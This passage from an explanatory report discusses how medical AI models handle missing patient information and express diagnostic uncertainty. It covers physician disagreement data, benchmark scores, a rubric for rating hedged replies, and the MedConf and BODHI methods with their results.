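| Some reducible | 28.0% |

Physicians agreed about as well on medically ambiguous questions as on clear ones, but disagreed twice as often when information was missing. A model's score for handling missing information is less certain because the physicians often differ on what a good reply would be. The question labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

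Missing information also complicates LaRocco and colleagues' choice between listing options and making no recommendation. If the doctor has a blood result that she hasn't entered, the most useful output may be a request for it.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes good health responses as recognising when more context is needed and explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence. The company reports that physicians found fewer failures to seek needed context in responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, than in those from older models or other physicians. It gives no separate figure for how well the model expresses uncertainty.

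High overall scores can't fill that gap. Becker's Physician Leadership reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, when it ran in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians. The ordinary version scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and physicians scored 43.7. These totals combine many qualities, so a model that is overconfident when information is missing could still score well by giving thorough answers.

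### "Consult a doctor" and the missing test

The five-point scale in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) gives generic hedging a low score and a reply that identifies the source of the doubt a higher one, which is the distinction a clinician would need. The scale would apply to the breathless man roughly as follows.

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
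| "This is definitely pneumonia." | 1 |
| "I can't be certain. Please consult a doctor." | 2 |
| "Without a natriuretic peptide result, I can't exclude heart failure." | 3 |
| "Pneumonia and heart failure are both plausible. Measure natriuretic peptide, because a low level would make heart failure unlikely." | 5 |

Natriuretic peptides are hormones that the heart releases under strain. The last reply gives the doctor the options, the missing fact and a reason to obtain it. It is also easier to check than a confidence value alone, since she can see whether the test is already in the record. A reply would score 4 if its confidence matched the evidence but it didn't suggest how to resolve the doubt.

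Jiang and colleagues' scale gives a model no more than 2 for information seeking if it neither requests essential information nor finds an acceptable alternative, however many other useful questions it asks. They have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores, or whether replies with higher scores lead to better decisions.

Ren and colleagues built MedConf, a method that estimates a model's confidence in a diagnosis by checking for missing facts about the patient. The model first proposes a diagnosis and retrieves the expected symptoms from medical references. It then marks each symptom as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient has reported, and calculates a confidence value from those marks. In the researchers' own tests, MedConf separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than the strongest methods of the other types. A designer could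 show the doctor the list of missing symptoms as well as the confidence value.

Ren and colleagues also used confidence values to decide when a model should stop questioning a simulated patient and give a diagnosis.

| Source of confidence | Average length of consultation (utterances) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 5 | 24% |
| Agreement | 18 | 30% |
| Asking | 25 | 36% |
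| MedConf | 18 | 36% |

Confidence measured from token probabilities was high too early, so the model stopped before it had enough information. Asking the model for its confidence led to as many correct diagnoses as MedConf but required longer consultations. Even with the best methods, almost two-thirds of diagnoses were wrong, so reaching the confidence threshold was a poor sign that the model was ready to answer.

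Designers can make a model ask far more questions by changing how it works through a case. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework by Maximin Lange and colleagues that prompts models to seek context and express doubt. With BODHI, the rate of asking a suitable clarifying question rose from under 8% to 97% for one model and from zero to about 74% for another. Lange and colleagues have tested BODHI only on written cases, where an extra question doesn't take up a doctor's time.
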